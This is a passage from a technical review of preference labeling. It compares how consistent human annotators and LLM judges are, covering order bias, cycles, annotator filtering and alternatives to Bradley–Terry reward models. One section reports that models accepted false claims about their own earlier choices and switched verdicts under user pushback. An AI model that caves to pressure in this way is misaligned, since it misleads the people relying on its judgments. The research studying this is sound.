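Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. To prevent this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, which they take as evidence that shifting criteria caused much of the inconsistency.

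The rubric made judges less sensitive to order, but there is no sign that it made their verdicts on different pairs more consistent with each other. Flips account for at least 89% of every tested model's hard-set TOV, so a 16.1% drop in flips should have lowered TOV by about 14% or more on its own. TOV fell by less, so the part not due to flips probably grew. Some growth is expected, because a verdict that stops flipping can expose a cycle that the flips had hidden.

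Combining the verdicts of several models in a panel helped a little. A panel of three strong models had a hard-set IPI of 0.245, compared with 0.250 for its best member alone. For three weaker models, combining verdicts lowered the hard-set IPI from 0.415 to 0.400 and the easy-set IPI from 0.133 to 0.116.

**Debates**, in which several copies of one model took roles such as critic and scientist and argued before voting, usually made results worse. Debate raised the hard-set IPI of Qwen3-4B, where lower is better, from 0.386 to 0.651. It lowered that of Qwen3-30B from 0.649 to 0.518 compared with answering without an explanation, but the same model scored 0.413 when it explained its verdict without a debate. Explanations don't help every judge, however. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 0.467 with them and 0.349 without.

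Training a model as a judge reduced IPI in five of six cases. M-Prometheus-7B scored 0.528 on the hard set, compared with 0.815 for the general-purpose model it was built from. Noise alone cannot push the expected IPI above 0.667, so presentation order must have strongly influenced the general-purpose model.

**Scoring each answer separately** would avoid cycles, because numbers always form a ranking. But a judge's scores often don't match its own comparisons. GPT-5-Chat, the best of the 13 on this test, preferred the answer it had scored higher on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones, while DeepSeek-V3 did so on 20.2% of hard pairs. Ties probably explain much of the mismatch, since a judge counts as inconsistent if it gives two similar answers the same score and then picks a winner. Reversals alone are an unlikely explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 would then have given the losing answer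 the higher score on about 80% of hard pairs.

SAGE's main advantage is its low cost. A full run on one set takes 19,500 verdicts and costs under $7 with an inexpensive model, according to Feng and colleagues. They estimate that using people for the hard set would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days if one person read around the clock. In a separate timing test, people took 10.4 minutes per hard comparison, which would make the total 3,380 hours, or about 141 days. Feng and colleagues also found that judges with better SAGE scores tend to be more accurate.

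### When labelers are told they chose something else

People and models can also be compared by misreporting their own choices to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the choice-blindness study mentioned earlier, Wenbin Wu had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After ten of the comparisons, each worker explained their choice. The page showed the response they had picked in six of these cases, and in the other four it showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

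The workers failed to report the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%). Their explanations fell into three groups:

- In 42 cases, the reasons matched the response on the screen, so the workers were defending the one they had rejected.
- In 69 cases, the reasons matched the response they had originally picked.
- In 71 cases, the reasons were too vague to match either.

A worker can fail to report a swap and still have a preference. In the 69 cases, the workers seem to have remembered what they liked about their original choice. The page also showed only one response, without a label, which made the swap hard to spot. The swap came after the worker had chosen, so missing it doesn't show that the original label was wrong. Asking the worker to compare the same pair again would be a more direct test.

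Wu also falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other response. Each model's first answer, with its reasons, was still in the conversation. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the first answer contained only the chosen label, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. These models had apparently relied on the text of their earlier reasons rather than judging the responses again. Six others rejected nearly all false claims with or without the reasons.

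The human and model results are not comparable because people had to notice that a text had changed, while models could reread the conversation and find their own choice in it. Models did much worse when the user openly disagreed with them. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Wu didn't test people under the same pressure.

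In the study's last experiment, Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate by reversing a random share of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and training two small reward models on the altered data. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

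The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If labelers prefer response A to response B 90% of the time and 16% of the labels are then reversed, A wins 77% of the recorded comparisons. The fitted score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but A still ranks first. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more damage, almost destroying the reward model's ability to tell responses apart. The 91% is the share of swaps that went unnoticed, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels are wrong in practice.

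### Whether stronger models are more consistent

The evidence on whether more capable models are more consistent depends on how consistency is defined. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested the risk attitudes of 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their eight tests included surveys, gambles and requests for advice on real dilemmas. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. More capable models were more consistent on all eight tests, although the relationship was only weakly significant on one.

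Most of these tests measure whether a model answers the same question similarly each time. For the surveys, Fish and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. For advice, they checked whether a model's different responses to the same dilemma were about equally risky. The gambles also test whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other. For example, someone who prefers a guaranteed $8 to a gamble should also prefer a guaranteed $9 to it. A capable model can answer these questions with a formula, but two of seven newer models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed the study's minimum standards for competence and consistency.

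In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) linked questions through the wording of the statements instead. They wrote 100 "value ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from worst to best, for example from a deep recession to a mild one. A model chose 20 times between each version and each of 30 other statements. If a model prefers A to B and prefers an improved A to the original, it should also prefer the improved A to B. A's win rate against B should therefore never fall as A improves. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

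| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |

GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also slightly outscored GPT-5.4. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions from the same ladder directly, every model in the table chose the better one at least 95% of the time. The failures appeared only when a third statement connected the comparisons.

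The ladder score also has weaknesses. One changed answer out of 20 can turn a pass into a failure. A model can also pass without responding to the improvements, for example by always picking the first option. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates barely rose from the bottom of the ladders to the top. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a significant trend, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4-Mini. A flat curve is reasonable when the other statement is much better or worse than all seven versions, so a flat curve alone doesn't show whether a model is coherent.

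These results are compatible if capability mainly makes a model repeat its answers and does less to make different answers consistent with each other. SAGE also fits this explanation, since the small Qwen3-4B had a lower hard-set IPI (0.388) than GPT-5-Chat (0.436). But the ladder study includes only one model family with several sizes, so it can't rule out a general trend.

More reasoning also has mixed effects. It raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models on the ladders but lowered GLM-4.5's. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer models reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their failures became. It measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from random variation rather than steady bias. This share can rise while a model becomes more consistent. For example, if reasoning cuts bias from 10 units to 1 and variation from 10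 to 5, variation halves but its share of the error rises from 50% to 83%.

### Designing a fair comparison

Small differences between the human test and the model test can decide which side looks more consistent.

| Difference between the tests | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Different people answer the related questions | People look less consistent |
| People remember their first answer | People look more consistent |
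| The model's platform returns a stored answer | The model looks more consistent |
| People get closer pairs than the model | People look less consistent |
| The researcher drops people who contradict themselves | People look more consistent |

As in any axiom test, the same person should answer every question in a related set. Three responses make three pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders and then once more makes nine questions. At SAGE's pace for hard comparisons, these take about an hour and a half. Comparing all six of SAGE's answers in both orders would take one person more than five hours even without repeats, so three or four responses are more practical. The earlier precautions against memory and drift still apply, and the model should get the same questions, instructions and tie option as the people.

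Disagreement between labelers is worth measuring separately. A researcher can have several people and several models judge the same pairs, then report agreement within and between labelers for each group. Asking one model 50 times is not equivalent to asking 50 people, because its answers don't show how another model would answer.

In their study of risk attitudes, Fish and colleagues kept 547 of 840 people and 29 of 54 models. They excluded people mainly for inattention, misunderstanding the instructions or apparently using AI to write their answers, and models for poor reasoning or inconsistent answers. These rules suited that study, but researchers studying consistency can't exclude labelers for being inconsistent and then compare the rest. They should use separate questions to check attention and competence, and report the results with and without exclusions.

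A study also needs about 480 unrelated pairs from people, and as many from the model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 33% and 25%. With two comparisons per pair and 10.4 minutes per comparison, the human half would take about 166 hours, not counting repeats. The study needs more pairs if several come from the same person or question.

The reporting rules in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, would help preference studies too. Under these rules, developers should state the number of human participants and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Preference studies should also state whether each result describes one person or a pool of people.

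The comparison should use the procedures the developer would use to collect labels. A developer who plans to ask three people and take the majority should test that procedure against the planned model procedure, such as asking one model judge about each pair in both orders. The developer has to run each complete procedure at least twice on the same pairs, with new people from the same pool for each repeat. Disagreement between people then counts as part of the human result, because it will affect the labels the developer receives.

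## Whether consistent labelers are also accurate

A labeler who always picks the longer response passes the consistency tests. If the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, this labeler is right 60% of the time. Another labeler judges quality but makes random mistakes, picking the better response 95% of the time when the two responses are far apart in quality and 55% of the time when they are close. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the second labeler is right 75% of the time.

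| | Always picks the longer | Noisy judge of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change on repetition | 0% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts | 60% | 75% |
| Correct verdicts, majority of 11 answers | 60% | 82% |

The second labeler often breaks the axioms but is still the better one to hire. Repeating a question helps only with the second labeler, because the first makes the same mistakes every time.

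### How contradictions limit accuracy

The case for the tests assumes that a correct ranking exists. Each flip then includes one right verdict and one wrong one, so a flip rate of 40% means that at least 20% of the verdicts are right and at least 20% are wrong. In general, a labeler with flip rate F who never calls a tie has an accuracy between F/2 and 1 − F/2. A high flip rate therefore rules out high accuracy, but a labeler who never flips could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

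If three verdicts form a cycle, one or two of them are wrong, but if they fit a ranking, any number of them may be wrong, from none to all three.

Feng and colleagues apply this argument to TOV, the smallest number of a judge's 30 verdicts that must change for all of them to fit one ranking. If each question has one correct ranking, the judge made at least that many errors. On the hard set, this means that at least 14% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts and at least 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's were wrong.

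The researchers also compared SAGE scores with the same 13 judges' error rates on questions with known answers. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response is written to look attractive, the rank correlations with error rates were 0.80 for SAGE's flip rate and 0.79 for TOV. On 599 questions from RewardBench2, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.88.

The minimum on errors can't by itself produce correlations this high, since a labeler who always picks the longer response would have a perfect TOV and many errors. More likely, stronger judges detect differences in quality better, which makes them more accurate and less affected by the order of the responses. The correlation would break down if some judges strictly followed a rule unrelated to quality.

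### Mistakes that repeat

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) shows how many errors a consistency check can miss in question answering. The researchers gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as by shuffling the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, and scored how often the answer stayed the same.

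| Consistency score | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers had about eight times the odds of being wrong. Yet 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent, because 90% of all answers were. Throwing out the inconsistent answers would lower the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 78% of the consistent mistakes, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

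Adding a second model doesn't catch all of these consistent mistakes. The two models shared 159 of them, about 3.5 times as many as if their errors were independent. Some overlap is expected because some questions are harder than others, but a panel misses any mistake that all its members share, whatever the cause.

Consistency can be an even weaker guide to accuracy when questions are hard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59 between a model's agreement with itself and its correctness. The most consistent model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on 77% of questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Those answers were wrong 48% of the time.

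### Why flips on close pairs cost little

Conversely, a judge can fail consistency tests and still produce a good ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Bruno Brocai and Maria Becker argue that overall flip rates penalize judges mainly for pairs that hardly matter.

The argument uses the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores of two responses differ by Δ, the better one wins with probability σ(Δ) and the worse one with probability σ(−Δ). The ratio of these probabilities is exp(Δ), so a verdict for the worse response has a log-likelihood lower by Δ. The worse response wins about 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2, but only about 5% of the time when it is 3. Such a verdict is therefore expected noise when the scores are close, but strong evidence that the judge erred when they are far apart.

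Log-likelihood measures how surprising a verdict is, not how much it damages a ranking. In a round robin, reversing any verdict moves one win from one response to another, however far apart they are. The damage depends on whether the errors cancel out. The table shows how many wins each of ten responses gets, from best to worst, under three sets of verdicts.

| Correct rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
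|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All nine neighboring pairs reversed | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Six farthest pairs reversed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most responses have one neighbor ranked just above them and one just below, so when the judge reverses every neighboring pair, they gain one win and lose one. The best response has only lower-ranked responses far from it, so it loses a win whenever the judge reverses a far pair that includes it. Six errors on far pairs leave the top four responses tied, while nine errors on neighboring pairs create ties only at the top and bottom of the ranking.

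Brocai and Becker found the same pattern in a simulation. All their simulated judges agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs, but the more their disagreements fell on far pairs, the worse their rankings were. The differences shrank when overall agreement was higher.

They then tested six small models as judges on two collections of 200 texts. One held school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and the other held student essays graded from 1 to 6. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The table gives results for four of the judges on the reading passages. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in the teachers' ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

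| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B reversed its verdict on 78% of pairs when the two texts were swapped, nearly always because it picked whichever came first. Even so, its ranking was not significantly worse than GPT-5.4-nano's. Combining the verdicts from both orders turned the reversals into ties, and the remaining verdicts were enough to separate easy texts from hard ones, but not to order those in the middle. The two GPT models were almost equally consistent overall, but the mini model reversed fewer verdicts on pairs far apart in difficulty and ranked the texts much better.

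Across 12 data points (six judges on two collections), ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with overall consistency, which was not statistically significant. Its correlation was 0.25 with consistency on close pairs and 0.90 with consistency on far pairs. Transitivity violations had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy, about as strong as that of overall consistency. Almost all of these violations involved ties, and no judge produced a measurable share of outright cycles.

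One caveat to the 0.90 is that human ratings decide which pairs count as far. A judge that ranks the texts differently from the teachers will see some of the teachers' far pairs as close and flip its choices on them. Far-pair consistency therefore measures agreement with the teachers as well as consistency. It also requires a human ranking, which a researcher could compare directly with the judge's.

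### How both results can hold

The SAGE study found a strong link between consistency and accuracy, and the study of pair difficulty found a weak one. One reason is that SAGE's judges varied more in consistency, and a relationship that is clear across very different judges can disappear among similar ones. SAGE's 13 models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini-2.5-Pro, with flip rates on the easy set from 7% to 28%. In the other study, 10 of the 12 data points had consistency between 73% and 84%, and the remaining two both came from Gemma-3-4B.

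The samples are also small. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.56 runs from about zero to 0.86, and the interval around SAGE's 0.80 runs from about 0.4 to 0.94. These intervals overlap so much that the two results may not conflict.

The two studies also measured different kinds of accuracy. SAGE's comparison counted wrong verdicts, and every flip adds one. The other study scored a ranking of 200 texts, in which many wrong verdicts cancel out. Which measure matters depends on what the judge is used for. Gemma-3-4B could sort strong chatbots from weak ones, but it kept its verdict on close pairs only 9% of the time, and a developer who wants the best of several responses from one chatbot needs it to compare almost entirely close pairs.

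### Why order swaps reveal more than repeats

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of consistency with accuracy. The study collected about 541,000 verdicts at temperature 0 from 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. It used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which records human preferences; JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding; and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one.

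The main measure of accuracy was Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows four of the 17 judges that took the full consistency test on JudgeBench. Repeatability here is a reliability coefficient that equals 1 when a judge gives identical verdicts in every run.

| Judge | Repeatability | Flip rate | Kappa |
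|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% | 0.325 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 labelers and one of the least accurate. Across all 17, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.89 between a low flip rate and a high kappa on JudgeBench, but only 0.37 between repeatability and kappa. On MT-Bench, the correlation between a low flip rate and a high kappa is 0.83.

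Swapping the order of the two options can expose a steady order bias that repeating the question would miss. Consistency and accuracy are linked partly by arithmetic, because when a labeler reverses its verdict on the same pair, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A developer who can run only one consistency test should still choose the swap.

The same data suggest that current judges behave little like the labeler who always picks the longer response. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for each of the 21 judges, although the researchers tried only one judging prompt.

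Accuracy also depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so it was fairly good at predicting which answer people liked but poor at finding the correct one. Norman and colleagues recommend testing every judge on at least one benchmark of each kind.

They also warn that raw agreement overstates how well judges match people. On MT-Bench, the judges matched 79–85% of human verdicts, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally likely outcomes, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from disagreement over which pairs are tied.

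### What an inconsistent human answer means

A person who answers inconsistently may have no preference to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides people's answers into four types. Its examples come from PRISM, where some people rated the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale.

- **Non-attitude:** the person has no preference and answers because the task demands it. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.
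- **Constructed preference:** the person forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out at the time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the next time.
- **Measurement artifact:** the answer reflects a confusing task or careless reading. A response that merely repeated the user's prompt got 47 and 1.
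- **Genuine preference:** the person holds a real view, which may still be unsettled. One annotator gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot that agreed with a political opinion.

The researchers would drop or give less weight to non-attitudes, redesign questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the task when it causes artifacts, and train without reservation only on genuine preferences.

Researchers classified 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They found 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine preference. These counts cover only ratings that changed a lot, so they don't show that most labels are non-attitudes. The researchers also based the categories partly on the content of the exchange. For example, they count an unstable rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because they see nothing in a greeting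 to have a preference about.

An annotator's preferences can be genuine and stable but still mislead a developer. Suppose a developer asks which response is more helpful, meaning more emotionally supportive, but an annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative. That annotator can pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the developer intended. To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they read the instructions or comparing groups statistically.

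### Whether filtering removes noise or careful people

If inconsistent answers carry less information, one obvious remedy is to remove the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this remedy on PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100.

They grouped the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio far below 1 means the person rated requests on the same theme alike. They treated people whose ratio was above the median as inconsistent.

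The consistent half rated the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half. Dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points, not by the full 13.2 points that the paper attributes to filtering.

The paper also reports that filtering changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix's simulation with random panels of five people, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half took part, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. If all 150 requests counted, these are 11.3% and 7.3%, which add up to about the published 18.6%. Removing only the inconsistent people may therefore change closer to 11% of verdicts. Either figure is large enough to matter for a safety dataset.

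It's doubtful that the people removed were the unreliable ones. Li and colleagues wrote their requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful reader should rate requests on the same theme differently. Suppose two themes each contain three harmless requests and three harmful ones:

| | Harmless, self-harm theme | Harmful, self-harm theme | Harmless, finance theme | Harmful, finance theme | Ratio |
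|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who judges by topic | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater who judges each request | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | about 1 |

The filter would keep the first rater and remove the second. It may also remove people who answer erratically, but the ratio doesn't distinguish them from people who read closely. Keeping raters who judge by topic could also explain part of the 13-point gap, if they give high scores to harmless requests on alarming subjects.

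Ratings of reworded requests provide better evidence of noise. The researchers found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and people's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But some of the difference may not be noise. The version that mentioned ignoring alarms averaged 80 and the other averaged 65, so people may have read the first as more reckless.

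Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Filtering out people based on their ratings could therefore remove some groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign of this, since personal traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

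Tests on known spammers give another reason for caution about treating consistent labelers as accurate. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets, one of safety ratings of chatbot conversations and one from a survey of online workers. The datasets' creators had identified low-quality annotators by other means, such as failed quality checks. Most of these spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so a filter that penalizes variation would keep them.

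The three standard filters in the study often removed honest people with unusual opinions instead of spammers. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved away from those of the real participants, even though 15% and 19% of the annotators were spammers. Similarly, in the simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025), traditional statistical models made good annotators look bad because two groups disagreed systematically.

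A developer can reduce these risks by measuring inconsistency only on exact repeats of a question, and by checking which labelers would be removed before removing any. Removing only a labeler's unstable answers also does less harm than removing all of their answers.

### Reporting results by pair difficulty

A labeler's overall flip rate depends on the test pairs as much as on the labeler. A labeler that flips on 40% of close pairs and 5% of far pairs has an overall flip rate of 33% if four fifths of the test pairs are close, and 12% if only one fifth are.

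Reliability coefficients have the same weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

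A useful report would therefore give these figures separately for close, middle and far pairs:

- the number of pairs and how the researcher measured the gap between responses;
- the flip rate and the repeat rate;
- the share of correct verdicts, wherever correct answers or a trusted human ranking exist.

It should also give the correlation between the labeler's full ranking and the reference ranking, since the verdicts on single pairs don't determine it. It should report the direction of errors as well as their rate. Zhu's judge had an overall error rate of 4.7%, which doesn't show that the judge was lenient: it accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those the answer contained.

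Flips on far pairs are worth inspecting individually. The labeler may have made a mistake, or may consider the two responses similar even though the reference ranking places them far apart. In the second case, the developer has to decide whether to trust the labeler or the reference ranking.

The hardest part is measuring the gap without a reference ranking. Brocai and Becker suggest asking annotators how close two responses are, or treating disagreement between annotators as a sign of closeness. The first method assumes that people can judge closeness reliably. The second would mislabel some far pairs as close, because people with different values can disagree strongly about two very different responses.

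## What the violations do to a learned reward

Collecting more labels corrects for some violations but not others. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, and they shrink the gaps between scores but seldom reverse them, as the earlier experiment with deliberately reversed labels showed. Order bias has much the same effect if the developer shows each pair in a random order. Cycles, menu effects and disagreement between labelers remain however many labels the developer collects, because the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent them.

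### Order bias

The judge from the order-swap example picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Without the position effect, its preference for A would correspond to a score gap of 0.49. But the gap a reward model learns depends on how often A came first.

| How often A came first | Labels for A | Learned score gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 80% | 1.39 |
| Half the time | 60% | 0.41 |
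| A quarter of the time | 50% | 0 |
| Never | 40% | −0.41 |

Randomizing the order, like averaging the two orders, preserves which response scores higher but shrinks the gap between their scores, here by about 17%. When the position bias is strong, small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. With a position effect of 3, a true gap of 5 becomes 2.8, but a true gap of 1 becomes 0.2. A developer can't correct this by multiplying every score by the same number.

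A fixed order does more harm. Suppose a developer compares an old chatbot with a new one, and the software always lists the new one's response first. If the two are equally good, a judge with a position effect of 0.90 still picks the new one 71% of the time, and the reward model learns a false gap of 0.90. The reward model doesn't receive position as an input, so it attaches the extra reward to whatever sets the new chatbot's responses apart, such as bullet points or a warmer tone. Training then makes the next chatbot use more of these features. Collecting more labels in the same order would only make the estimate of the false gap more precise.

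### Cycles

Suppose labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 90% of the time, and the developer collects equally many labels on each pair. In the best Bradley–Terry fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because a small increase in a response's score changes the loss in proportion to predicted wins minus actual wins, and that difference must be zero at the minimum. For every three labels, one on each pair, A wins 0.7 times on average, B 1.0 and C 1.3. The fitted scores are −0.42 for A, 0 for B and 0.42 for C.

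| Pair | Labels | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 40% |
| B against C | B wins 60% | B wins 40% |
| C against A | C wins 90% | C wins 70% |

The reward model ranks C first even though labelers prefer B to C. It predicts the wrong winner for two of the three pairs and underestimates the winner's large margin in the third.

Putting C first is defensible, since C beats A and B 65% of the time on average. But the ranking depends on which pairs the labelers saw. If the developer never asks them to compare A and C, the reward model can fit the other two pairs perfectly by ranking A first. It then predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, although labelers would pick A only 10% of the time.

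Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that in any reward model, a response's score reflects how it did against the other responses in the training data. Unless the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, a reward model from one round of training may therefore be wrong about the responses the chatbot writes in the next.

### Learning from pairs without a single score

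Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. The chatbot then trains against an opponent to find a Nash equilibrium, a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time.

In the example above, the equilibrium is to write A one sixth of the time, B two thirds and C one sixth. Each response's share is proportional to how far the other two are from an even contest. C's 90% against A is 40 points above one half, so B gets four times the share of A or C. Against an opponent that always writes C, the mix wins

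1/6 × 10% + 2/3 × 60% + 1/6 × 50% = 50%,

and the result is the same against A or B. A chatbot trained hard on the Bradley–Terry reward would always write C and lose to B 60% of the time.

The equilibrium has a weakness too, because it includes A one time in six even though people prefer C to A nine times out of ten. Some variety may be reasonable if the cycle reflects a real conflict between good qualities, but if it arose because labelers ignored small differences in accuracy, Nash learning carries their mistake into the model's answers.

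The practical method, Nash-MD, trains the chatbot against a blend of its current and starting versions, which avoids storing every past version. Munos and colleagues prove that a simplified form of it converges to the equilibrium when the game includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. On a summarization task judged by another language model, the best of six versions won 60% of comparisons with a chatbot trained on a reward model, and the worst won 28%. These results also depend on how good the reward model and the preference model are, so Munos and colleagues did not intend the experiment to show that Nash learning is better.

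A preference model also takes more computation to run than a reward model, since ranking 20 responses requires 190 comparisons instead of 20 scores. Order bias can return too, because the preference model reads one response before the other. Munos and colleagues assume that swapping the responses turns a probability of 70%, for example, into 30%. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that preference models of this kind remain sensitive to order even after training on shuffled pairs.

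Their alternative, the general preference model, scores each response separately but gives it several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds that A beats B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Exchanging A and B reverses the sign, so the model automatically satisfies order symmetry. If every response has the same second number, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.87), forming a cycle. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. Ranking 20 responses still takes only 20 runs of the model.

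Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of cyclic preferences from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. A model that gives each response a single score can predict at most two thirds of the preferences in a three-way cycle, so most of the Bradley–Terry results were close to the best possible for such a model, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as close to random guessing.

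On RewardBench, the general model raised average accuracy from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter base model, and from 74.9% to 82.3% with a smaller one. Each test pair has one correct winner, which a single score can represent, so the gains probably come from something other than the general model's ability to represent cycles.

The effect on chatbots was mixed. The researchers trained chatbots with each kind of model in four settings and compared them with GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval. After the last round, the chatbots trained with the general model had the higher win rate in all four. They also wrote longer answers, and after a correction for length they had the lower win rate in all four. One setting shows the pattern:

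| Trained with | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General preference model | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

A more flexible model of preferences can represent a labeler's cycles, but it can represent a taste for long answers just as well.

### Near-duplicates on the menu

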